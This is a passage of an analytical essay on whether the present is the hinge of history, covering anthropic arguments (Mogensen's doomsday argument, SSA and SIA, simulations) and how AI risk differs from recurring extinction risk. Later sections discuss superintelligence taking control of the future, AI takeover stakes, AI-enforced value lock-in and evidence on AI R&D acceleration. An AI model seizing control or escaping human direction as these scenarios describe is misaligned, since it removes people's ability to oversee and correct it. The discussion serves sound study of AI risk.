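MacAskill gives some reasons of the second kind, including that we live early in history, that the economy and technology are growing unusually fast, and that humanity still lives on a single planet. These would be just as true if the stars lasted longer. They led him to a probability between 0.1% and 1%, although he said the range "feels very made-up and very unstable". A probability of 0.1% is large enough to avoid most worries about acting on tiny chances, since people wear seat belts against much lower risks. But the chance that any one person's efforts would make the difference is far smaller.

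## What our apparent importance may be evidence for

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill argues that the claim that we live at the most influential time is suspicious as well as improbable. He compares it to dealing out a deck of cards and finding them in perfect order. Every other order was just as improbable, but perfect order would be likely if nobody had shuffled the deck, so the dealer should suspect that nobody did.

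If we seem to be among the most important people who will ever live, there are at least three other explanations to consider. The future may be short, so that there are few people to compare us with. We may control much less of it than we think. Or we may be living in a computer simulation that will end long before the future it seems to lead to. Any of these would tend to lower the value of trying to protect the long-run future. (We may also just be reasoning badly, which MacAskill finds easier to believe than a simulation.)

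### Mogensen's doomsday argument

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) argues that our importance is evidence that humanity will soon die out. He assumes that the time of perils hypothesis is true. People in earlier centuries couldn't foresee how their actions would affect our survival, and much less will depend on people in later ones, so we rank near the top in importance.

He then simplifies the possibilities:

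1. Either 100 billion people will ever live, because humanity dies out during the time of perils, or 100 trillion will, because it survives.
2. Leaving our importance aside, we are 95% confident that the total will be 100 trillion.
3. Ten billion people live during the time of perils, and they are the ten billion most important people whichever total is right.
4. SSA applies, with everyone who ever lives as the reference class.

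If 100 billion people ever live, a random person has a 10% chance of being among the ten billion most important. If 100 trillion do, the chance is 0.01%. So our importance is a thousand times less likely if humanity survives, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.001. This lowers the odds of survival from 19:1 to 0.019:1 and raises the probability of extinction during the time of perils from 5% to about 98%.

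The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Harris calculates that if the short future contained 200 billion people instead of 100 billion, the probability of extinction would still be about 96%. Counting only the top billion people, or the top 100 million, wouldn't change the result, because the same number would appear in both fractions.

Mogensen defines a person's importance by the most consequential thing they could do. For each action open to them, we add up the sizes of the changes it might make to the value of history, for better or worse, weighting each by its probability given the person's evidence. The largest total is that person's importance. As with influence, a person can be important without acting, but importance also includes the power to do harm.

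The effect on the expected size of the population is large, but less drastic than a 98% chance of extinction might suggest. Before the update, the expected total number of people is

0.05 × 100 billion + 0.95 × 100 trillion ≈ 95 trillion

and afterwards it is

0.981 × 100 billion + 0.0186 × 100 trillion ≈ 2 trillion

The expected total has fallen about fiftyfold but is still roughly twenty times the size of the short future. Nearly all of it comes from the 2% chance of survival.

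Making the long future even longer would hardly change this figure. If survival led to a trillion trillion people instead of 100 trillion, its probability after the update would fall to about 1 in 500 billion, again offsetting the huge population, and the expected total would still be about 2 trillion. The expected total can never exceed 100 billion divided by the original 5%, because it is the harmonic mean of the two possible totals, weighted by their original probabilities.

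But 2 trillion is the expected number of people who will ever live, not the number that anyone's action would add. Even if the risk of extinction is 98%, reducing it to 97% would add about a trillion people to the expected total, exactly as much as reducing a risk of 5% to 4% would.

The answer is different if the action changes the risk that we estimate *before* considering our importance. If it lowers that estimate from 5% to 4%, Mogensen's update gives a 97.7% chance of extinction instead of 98.1%. The action then adds about 480 billion people to the expected total, about half as many as it would have added without the update. With a trillion trillion people at stake, the action would still add only about 500 billion, instead of the 10^22 it would have added without the update. An anthropic argument can therefore reduce the action's value by half or almost to nothing, depending on how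 large we assume the future could be.

### Doubting our control

Someone can accept the argument so far without concluding that the end is near. Mogensen asks whether we could instead revise our view of history so that our position would be ordinary even in a long future.

If existential risk never falls, the danger we face would be ordinary, but the future would be short, as it is in Ord's model. Risk might instead fall, stay low for a very long time, and rise again when the stars stop shining in about 10^14 years. If enough people are alive then, the danger we face could be close to the average. But those people would have far fewer later lives to protect than we do, so we would still be unusually important.

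Mogensen's preferred solution is to doubt that we can affect the outcome. Our efforts may have no lasting effect because institutions and social networks are too complicated for anyone to steer. In that case we aren't unusually important, so our importance can't be evidence of anything. He leans towards this conclusion but isn't sure of it, and he doesn't know whether reducing extinction risk would still be a high priority if it were true.

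For us to be ordinary, we would need to have far less control over the future than we seem to. Suppose ten billion people share control equally over the fate of 100 trillion. Each person's share is then worth 10,000 lives. If a typical person in the far future can affect the equivalent of one life, our shares would have to be 10,000 times smaller to match, and human decisions would together account for just 0.01% of the outcome. This may be true of some natural disasters, but it is hard to believe about nuclear war, which can't happen unless people start one. Alternatively, a few leaders might have nearly all the control, in which case they, rather than most of us, would have reason to find their own importance suspicious.

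Even if we are powerless, we live at a time when people seem able to destroy humanity or save it. If only ten billion people ever live at such a time, then *seeming* to be important is also a thousand times less likely in the long future, and a new doomsday argument could start from our apparent importance. Doubting our control would answer this argument only if people in many later periods would have the same impression.

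### Why birth rank is supposed to be different

Mogensen's argument derives from one that Brandon Carter and John Leslie made about birth rank, the number of people born before you plus one. Mogensen puts ours at about 60 billion. The chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 100 billion if 100 billion people ever live, and 1 in 100 trillion if 100 trillion do. The likelihood ratio is again 0.001, so a 5% chance of extinction again becomes 98%.

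Few people accept this argument. A common reply, which Ken Olum defends in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses SIA. SIA multiplies the odds of the long future by a thousand, and learning that we are early divides them by a thousand, which brings us back to 5%.

SIA has a counterintuitive implication, which Nick Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have ruled out all but two theories. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Most people think the philosopher's reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is still better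 than SSA alone, and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion.

Mogensen agrees that the birth-rank argument fails, but he denies that SIA defeats his own argument. He says that before you learn your birth rank, you already know that you are at this place and time, and that one person would be here whether the total was 100 billion or 100 trillion people. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to find yourself here if the total is small. This cancels SIA's thousandfold boost to the long future. You also know from your place and time that you are among the first 100 billion people, so learning your exact birth rank gives you no further evidence.

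He thinks your importance is different. You can't infer it from the bare thought "I am here now", so learning how important you are gives you further evidence for extinction. You would have to apply SIA twice to cancel that evidence too.

This defence seems to fail on Mogensen's own figures. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the ten billion important ones is 10%, whether or not another 99.9 trillion people come later, because he assumes that all the important people live in the time of perils. Learning that you are important should therefore not change the odds that those later people will exist. Your location doesn't reveal whether you are important, but it doesn't reveal your exact birth rank either, and he accepts that learning your birth rank adds no further evidence.

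The table follows the odds through each step.

| Step | Odds of extinction against survival | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Apply SIA | 1 to 19,000 | 0.005% |
| Learn that you are among the first 100 billion | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Learn that you are important, according to Mogensen | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |
| Learn that you are important, if all the important people live early | 1 to 19 | 5% |

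Mogensen's result would follow if important people were equally likely to live at any time. In a population of 100 trillion, only 0.01% of the first 100 billion people would then be among the ten billion most important, and we would be surprised to be among them. But his argument starts from the time of perils hypothesis, on which the important people all live early.

Bostrom objects that the birth-rank argument works only if we count people in the distant future as part of our reference class. Mogensen sets this objection aside because all reasoning from frequencies requires some choice of class. But the choice matters a lot for longtermists, who often expect future minds to be digital. If such minds don't belong in our reference class, there could be 100 trillion of them without making our own position any more surprising. The argument would then suggest only that there will be few future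 people like us, and protecting the future could be as valuable as before.

### The surprise of being early

Buck Shlegeris makes a related point against MacAskill in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020). He argues that the suspicious fact is that we are early, not that early times are important.

In Mogensen's example, a random person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 100 billion people, and an early person has a 1 in 10 chance of being important. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being that early falls to 1 in 10 trillion, but an early person's chance of being important is still 1 in 10. As in Yudkowsky's calculation, almost all the improbability comes from being early.

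It also isn't strange for early times to be important. A small population on one planet can die out more easily than a large one spread across space, and a civilisation may develop technology that could destroy it before it develops technology that could make it safe. Both considerations would seem reasonable to someone who didn't yet know when they would live.

In Mogensen's argument, importance is only a sign that we live early, and any other property that only a fixed number of early people have would work equally well. Suppose ten billion people ever travel in a petrol car. A person is then a thousand times less likely to have done so if 100 trillion people ever live than if 100 billion do, so by the same reasoning, having travelled in one would make extinction 98% likely.

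Shlegeris also concludes that a low prior probability that we are important is a poor argument for leaving money to the future. If money can grow for many centuries, people who invest early have far better opportunities than most people ever will. Someone who finds it incredible that we could be so important should therefore also find it incredible that we could do so much good by investing.

None of this makes our earliness less surprising to someone who accepts SSA. Shlegeris thinks the low prior is mostly a reason to believe that the future is small, that we are in a simulation, or that we are deeply confused about where we are. On SIA, the size of the future offsets the low probability of being early, but other reasons for pessimism remain.

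Katja Grace has found a doomsday argument that comes from SIA itself. As far as we can tell, no civilisation has filled our part of the universe, so something must stop nearly every planet from producing one that does. The obstacle could come early, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or late, if civilisations like ours destroy themselves. If it comes late, more civilisations reach our stage and more observers have experiences like ours, so SIA favours a late obstacle. The post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises an objection to this reasoning and then withdraws it. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, uses a different method, averaging over how observers might be distributed in space, and estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year under either SSA or SIA, or about 18% over a century.

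In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin consider what such arguments imply about particular dangers. Suppose there are many civilisations, and we know what fraction of them last a long time. The chance that ours is one of them is then equal to that fraction. Long-lived civilisations contain more people, but a smaller proportion of those people live early, and the two effects cancel. If we don't know the fraction, finding ourselves early suggests that it is low. We should therefore become more worried about dangers that would threaten civilisations everywhere, but not about dangers peculiar to us. For instance, we should raise our estimate of how deadly supernovas are in general, but not our estimate of the chance that a particular nearby star will explode.

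### Simulated Earths

A future civilisation with enormous computing power might simulate the lives of people in its past. Simulated people could have the same experiences as the originals and be unable to tell that they were simulated. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that we are much more likely to be in such a simulation than in the physical world it imitates.

MacAskill thinks that the most influential period in history would be especially popular to simulate, just as historians today study the industrial revolution much more than fourth-century Indonesia. Seeming to live in that period is therefore a reason to suspect that we are simulated. Preventing extinction inside a simulation would probably achieve much less. The simulation may end soon anyway, and if we made it last longer, the people running it might run fewer others. Evidence that we live at a pivotal time may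 therefore do little to raise the probability that we live at such a time and are not simulated.

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, works out how such simulations would affect the choice between helping the far future and helping those alive now. A larger future offers more to gain, but it also has room for more simulated Earths, which makes it less likely that we are on the real one. The effect resembles the leverage penalty, but it comes from counting copies of ourselves.

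Let R be the size of the future compared with the present era on Earth, measured in conscious experience. Let q be the fraction of the future's experience that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage of development. If each simulated Earth contains as much experience as the real one, there are qR simulated Earths for every real one, and the chance of being on a real one is 1/(1 + qR).

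Helping those alive now does some good on any of these Earths. Helping the far future works only on a real one, because the simulations are short, but there it does kR times as much good. The factor k allows for how intense future experiences are and how hard they are to influence. The advantage of helping the far future is therefore

kR/(1 + qR)

When qR is much larger than 1, this is very close to k/q, and R has dropped out.

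Tomasik estimates k at 10. A few future minds might have extraordinarily intense experiences, which raises the average importance of influencing a given amount of future experience by a factor of 10,000. But the far future is perhaps a thousand times harder to influence for the better, ten times because it is harder to know whether an action will help or harm, and a further hundred times because later generations or machines may undo what we did. For q, Tomasik supposes that about one part in 10,000 of future experience goes into simulations of the past and that 1% of these are of planets about to expand into space, which makes q one in a million.

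| Size of the future compared with the present era | Simulated Earths for each real one | Chance of being on a real one | Advantage of helping the far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 9,990 |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% | 5 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 10^30 | 10^24 | 1 in 10^24 | 10 million |

Beyond a certain point, enlarging the future makes no difference. But Tomasik's estimate still favours the far future by a factor of ten million. Without any simulations, the figure in the last row would have been 10^31, so the argument reduces the far future's advantage by 24 orders of magnitude.

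Tomasik says these inputs are very uncertain. The fraction of experience that goes into simulating planets like ours could be close to 100% or below 10^-15. Tomasik also gives priority to reducing suffering, so the estimate isn't mainly about extinction. One of the short-term projects it considers is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and die in them. A long-term project might be to persuade people not to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals. Later generations are less likely to undo work that prevents extinction, so the discount for that work should probably be smaller. Removing the hundredfold discount altogether would raise the advantage to a billion.

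Simulations might also last much longer than Tomasik assumes. People in them would then have long futures to influence, so working for the far future would be more valuable. Such futures would probably still matter less than the real one, since a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers support, and it will want to use some of them for other things. And if simulated people aren't conscious, their numbers are no reason to favour short-term help. In that case much of the far future may not matter either, because many of the people in it might be digital.

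In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Carl Shulman replies to MacAskill that simulations don't reduce what the real people can do. He imagines that people at the pivotal time influence 10^60 later people, and that simulators replay their lives 10^50 times. If each simulated person can affect only their own life, the simulated people together affect 10^50 lives, and the real people still have ten billion times as much influence. Someone choosing a policy for everyone in this position, real and simulated, should therefore choose mainly with the real people in mind. Shulman accepts that this might not hold if most of the value in history lay inside simulations.

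Shulman and Tomasik are closer on this point than they first appear. Both think most of what is at stake lies outside the simulations, and neither's figures make short-term help the better choice. Tomasik also argues that the number of simulations should grow with the size of the future, so a larger future doesn't keep increasing the advantage of long-term work over short-term help.

### Deciding for one copy or for all of them

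MacAskill wasn't fully persuaded by Shulman's reply. Suppose we are a thousand times less likely to be real if we seem to live at the most influential time than if we seem to live at the twentieth most influential. The most influential time may well be less than a thousand times as influential as the twentieth. In that case, he suggested, we should give more weight than before to the possibility that our time is only the twentieth most influential.

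Shulman's own figures show what this disagreement depends on. He compares the pivotal time with a less important one, in which people influence 10^55 later people and have their lives simulated 10^42 times. Suppose we don't know which of the two we live in and think them equally likely.

Someone who regards themselves as a single person, real or simulated, multiplies the influence of the real people by the chance of being one of them. This gives 10^60/10^50, or 10^10 people, for the pivotal time and 10^55/10^42, or 10^13 people, for the less important time. The *less* important time should then weigh a thousand times more in their decision.

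But all the copies have the same evidence and reason in the same way, so whatever one of them decides, the others decide too. Someone who chooses for all of them doesn't need to ask which copy they are. The real people at the pivotal time influence 10^60 others, and those at the less important time influence 10^55, so the pivotal time now gets 100,000 times more weight in the decision.

A commenter on the post objected to reasoning as a single copy. MacAskill's suggestion combines SSA with causal decision theory, which counts only what a person's own choice causes. The commenter pointed out that this combination can recommend a different action from the one everybody would want if they could agree on a policy beforehand. Combining SSA with evidential decision theory avoids the conflict, because it treats one's own choice as evidence of what all the copies choose. Combining causal decision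 theory with SIA also avoids it, because SIA makes it equally likely that we are real at either time.

In Tomasik's table, deciding as a single person and deciding for all of one's copies give the same answer. In the last row, a single person who works for the far future has a 1 in 10^24 chance of doing 10^31 times as much good as short-term help would, so the expected good is ten million times as great. If they choose for all the copies, the far-future work succeeds on the one real Earth and does 10^31 units of good, while short-term help does one unit on each of about 10^24 Earths, so the ratio is again ten million.

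The answers differ when we aren't sure that any simulations exist. Suppose we are 99% confident that there are none, and assign the other 1% to the case in the last row of the table. A single person is then almost certainly real, and helping the far future is about 10^31 times better than short-term help, the same as if we ignored simulations. For someone who decides for all the copies, short-term help does good on 10^24 Earths in the 1% case, so its expected value is 10^22 units, and the advantage of the far future falls to a billion. This is why Tomasik thinks that even a small probability of simulations greatly weakens the case for considering only the far future. That probability raises the value of short-term help but doesn't change the value of real people's efforts to protect the future.

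Stuart Armstrong, whose approach Tomasik adapts, applies the same idea to the doomsday argument in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011). He replaces the question of how probable extinction is with a choice between two coupons. One pays out if an event happens that leads to a large human population. The other pays out if an unrelated, equally probable event happens. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, everyone who faces the choice will choose alike, and the population will be 100 trillion if the first event happens and 100 billion if it doesn't.

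People who care about the average benefit per person should prefer the unrelated coupon by a factor of about 500, because it may pay out in a small population, where a given benefit raises the average much more. They act as if they expected doom, even though they think the two events are equally likely. People who care about the total benefit should value the coupons equally, since each has the same chance of paying the same amount. Most arguments for protecting a vast future add up the value of the lives in it, and people who reason this way on behalf of all their copies have no reason to bet on doom just because they live early.

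## How AI risk differs from a recurring chance of extinction

In Ord's model, a high risk means a short future because the same danger returns every century and a catastrophe leaves nothing behind. Neither assumption has to hold for AI, because humanity may have to survive the arrival of superhuman AI only once, and an AI that took control could build a civilisation of its own.

### A danger that people face once

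Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at every kind of thinking. In a view of it that MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, people build an AI in the coming decades or centuries that can improve its own intelligence. In this scenario, each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, and it becomes more intelligent than all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. It can then control what happens to humanity and every star it can reach. Human values shape the rest of the future if people have managed to give them to the AI, and otherwise the AI's own goals do.

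Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still holds a similar view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They also think governments could prevent this if they responded aggressively enough.

A danger that occurs only once can look the same as a recurring one in any single century. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in each century until it does arrive, and a 20% chance of killing everyone when it does. The risk this century is then 10%. Putting that figure into Ord's model gives humanity about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a hundred centuries. But if there are no other dangers, the chance is 80%, because the danger ends once superintelligence has arrived. This is a time of perils that lasts a single century, except that we don't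 know which century it will be.

Postponing a one-time danger doesn't remove it. If the future will otherwise end at a fixed date a million centuries away, delaying a 20% risk by one century gains only a fifth of a century on average, because the delay adds time only if the catastrophe happens. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% gains about 20,000 centuries on average. So a delay is valuable mainly if people use it to make the transition safer.

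### From doubt about the hinge to doubt about AI

MacAskill argues that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He finds that very hard to believe, so he concludes that we should doubt their view of superintelligence. They can't answer him by claiming only that our time is very influential, because on their view all later history depends on one event, the arrival of superintelligence.

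But their view may not imply that *we* are influential. Superintelligence could determine everything while nobody alive today knows how to affect the result, which would make our time pivotal but not influential. It could also arrive in 2300, when other people will be better placed to steer it. In both cases, their view of superintelligence is true but the hinge hypothesis is false.

The second way out is unavailable if superintelligence is only a few years away. It would also be odd to assume that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next million centuries. People built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and a civilisation that ever builds superintelligence will probably do so fairly soon after inventing computers. Most of the improbability of living near its arrival comes from our living early, and we already know that we do. Shlegeris made the same argument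 about importance in general.

### A catastrophe that leaves a large future

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our region at around 50%. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that no other civilisation would take our place. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if extinction left the region empty.

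After an AI takeover, the AI would probably build a growing civilisation. The future would be large either way, and the stakes would be the difference in value between a future that humans direct and one that AI directs. If the human future is worth a million centuries like ours and the AI future is worth 90% as much, the value of 100,000 centuries is still at stake. If the AI future is worthless, perhaps because the AI isn't conscious, the value of all million is at stake. If the AI future is better, the stakes are negative.

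Some people find that last possibility attractive. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. MacAskill expects most readers to think the AI civilisation would be worse than ours, but he points out that this is a judgment about the quality of a distant future. Anyone who thinks such judgments are hopeless, and that only extinction has predictable long-run effects, has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover.

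A large AI future doesn't by itself rescue the pessimist from Ord's result. Suppose the risk of a takeover is r in every century, and that a century is worth v under human direction and w under AI direction. Preventing a takeover now gains v − w in each century until one eventually happens, which comes to (v − w)/r on average. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is therefore worth

fr × (v − w)/r = f(v − w)

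and the risk has cancelled again. The AI civilisation might last a trillion years, but human control would last only about 1/r centuries, and that is all the action can extend. For the stakes to be vast, humans who keep control this century must also be likely to keep it for a very long time.

With an AI takeover, the prior also depends on whether AI minds belong in our reference class. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone this century and then lasts a million centuries, and a 90% chance that humans last just as long. If only humans count, our future lasts one century if AI takes over, and averaging 1/N gives a prior of about 10% that ours is the most influential century left, just as it did for extinction. If AI minds also count, N is a million in both cases and the prior is one in a million. MacAskill's sceptical argument is therefore much stronger against an AI takeover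 than against ordinary extinction, but only if AI minds count.

Counting AIs as observers also weakens Mogensen's doomsday argument, which works only if the bad outcome leaves far fewer observers than the good one. If an AI takeover and human survival both lead to 100 trillion minds, our early position is equally surprising in either case, so it gives us no reason to expect a takeover.

Even a future that humans direct may contain few humans. Forethought's essay predicts that the vast majority of the beings we create will probably be AI. If AI minds don't count as observers like us, N, counted in people, could be modest even in the best future, and the prior would no longer be very low. The stakes would still be enormous for anyone who thinks those AI lives have value.

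### Lower risk afterwards, or new risks that last

Pessimists who expect AI to end the time of perils need to explain how it would. AI might bring society to technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it could. In Bostrom's urn analogy, almost no balls would be left to draw. Thorstad's worry that later technology will be more dangerous than ours would apply only until society reached maturity.

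MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even if AI didn't improve itself and computing power stopped growing soon.

If the danger comes from discoveries, making them faster can by itself create a time of perils. Suppose the discoveries of an ordinary century bring a 2% risk of extinction. If people make ten centuries' worth of discoveries in this century, the risk this century is about 18%. The risk can then fall close to zero if little remains to discover.

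The total risk would probably rise too, because human institutions would not speed up as much as science. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill imagined the last hundred years happening in ten. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day, and there would be a nuclear near miss every year.

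Surviving the arrival of superintelligence also doesn't guarantee safety, because each new generation of AI might bring another chance of losing control. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage in competition with others, including some he calls "locust-like". If they are, people could align the first superintelligence and still lose the future later to rivals that care less about anything other than growth. The takeover risk would then recur, and the stakes would shrink to those in the formula above.

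MacAskill describes a system that could ban dangerous technologies for as long as it lasted, but could also preserve a tyranny. A government trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution. The AI controls the police and the military, or they consist of AIs and robots designed to obey the constitution. The government stores copies of the AI in many places and can reload the original at any time to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goals.

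### Permanence without extinction

A time can be pivotal even if nobody is in danger of dying. MacAskill calls one such view Value Lock-In: people will soon invent technology that lets those alive at the time keep their values in control of civilisation indefinitely. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold the best-known version of this view, but lock-in doesn't require an AI to escape human control.

In the past, rulers died, and they couldn't determine what the next generation would believe. In a hypothetical from Forethought's essay, Stalin trains an AI to imitate him closely, then fills the government, the police and the army with copies. A later dictatorship might not need to spy on its citizens, because it could design them to approve of it. Less sinister choices could also last. If parents and companies design new minds to share the moral views of their time, moral progress may lose one of its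 main sources, the disagreement of new generations with old ones.

Expanding into space could make an early advantage permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the concern that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, perhaps gaining a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun. It could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first may keep them.

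Lock-in might begin before any of this technology exists. A government that can hold power for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If each step has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which cover about 10,000 years. By contrast, with a constant 10% risk of losing power every ten years, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 10^47. A billion years would take only 27 steps, with a 6% chance of completing them. These results assume that each period of control is twice as long as the last, which no government has managed for more than a few steps.

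Sceptics can point out that every past regime and ideology has changed or disappeared. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot. The analogy shows that change needn't continue forever just because it has continued so far. However, we know from long experience that roulette wheels stop, whereas nobody has yet built an AI that can enforce a constitution for a century.

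### How near the transition may be

The most direct evidence about timing is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

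Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have much more than doubled researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. AI speeds up only the methods, so they must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' work, so AI must have multiplied that work by four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

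Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This result depends on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of the work. If experiments are more important than Cotra assumes, so that progress grows only with the cube root, each further doubling of the pace would take eight times as much work instead of four.

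The assessment is very uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would most want to check. Still, the estimated speed-up was larger than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

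This evidence is mostly about when superintelligence will arrive. In the example at the start, it would raise the 50% chance of arrival this century, perhaps close to 100%. That would nearly double this century's risk, from 10% to almost 20%, and so nearly double the value of removing a given fraction of it. The evidence gives us little reason to change the 20% risk if superintelligence arrives, or our view of how much depends on the outcome. Progress can also be fast while the immediate danger is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, although it said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

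### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill has become much more willing to believe that the present is pivotal. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he used to reason from long-run trends and the improbability of living at a special time. Since 2017 he had informally compared this approach with reasoning about how particular developments work, and he said the second had led to better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also thinks that the evidence about AI is far better than it was in 2017, and that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, don't share many of his views.

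In an August 2025 post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill gave a chance of more than one in three that an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities) would begin within ten years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future (how widely its possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century. On that estimate, at most two later centuries could each account for as much of the variance as ours, whereas if a million centuries shared it equally, each would account for only a millionth.

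That is close to saying we live at the hinge of history, but the variance measures how pivotal a century is, not how influential. MacAskill also hasn't adopted the view he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thinks most of this century's share comes from things other than extinction or AI takeover, such as who holds power and which values they make permanent.

He also hasn't shown that his old prior was wrong. A few good predictions about solar power are much weaker evidence than he required in his chapter. His new position is easier to defend if the prior mostly measured how surprising it is to live early.

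The practical change is clearer. The chapter concluded that altruists should generally invest for later generations, whereas MacAskill's work in 2026 includes proposals for an international project to develop human-level AI and a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. Saving is still an option. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), which he wrote with Mia Taylor, discusses spending money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion and on other things afterwards. Donors who followed this advice might wait years to spend their money, but probably not centuries.

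### If the transition is slow

People have often overestimated the importance of their own time. MacAskill cites the Chinese statesman Li Si, who more than 2,000 years ago urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler unified China, but his dynasty fell about 15 years later.

There are also more specific reasons to doubt that AI will bring a single decisive moment. Faster coding doesn't remove the need to decide which experiments are worth running. MacAskill himself expects regulation and slow physical experiments to hold back some sciences. New drugs will still need human trials, and an ideal study of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. Governments may also adopt AI much more slowly than companies do. Power could then shift over many decades, with chances to correct mistakes.

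A slower transition lowers the value of acting now, but not necessarily by much. Ten successive stages that each carry a risk of about 2.2% have the same total risk as a single transition that carries a 20% risk. Removing a tenth of the risk in the first stage is worth about an eleventh as much as removing a tenth of the risk in the single transition. If a million centuries are at stake, the first-stage reduction still adds about 1,800 centuries in expectation. For the sceptic's argument to work, equally dangerous stages must continue indefinitely, as in Ord's model.

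## The expected value of reducing AI risk now

Nobody knows whether existential risk will persist, fade or be concentrated in some other century. Someone deciding whether to fund work on AI safety therefore has to estimate the value of that work in each possible future, weight each estimate by the probability of that future, and add up the results.

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and so are the probabilities that follow. Consider three possibilities:

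- **Constant risk.** The total risk stays at 20% per century, so a catastrophe now would destroy a future worth only 5v.
- **Uniform prior.** The future could be vast, but each century is equally likely to be the decisive one, so its size cancels out. (The 0.01 points are then the programme's effect if the decisive century is ours.)
- **Lasting safety.** After this century the risk falls to 0.01% per century and stays there, so a catastrophe now would destroy about 10,000v.

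| Possibility | Value of the programme if it is true | Credence | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005v | 60% | 0.0003v | 2.9% |
| Uniform prior | 0.0001v | 39% | 0.00004v | 0.4% |
| Lasting safety | 1v | 1% | 0.01v | 96.7% |

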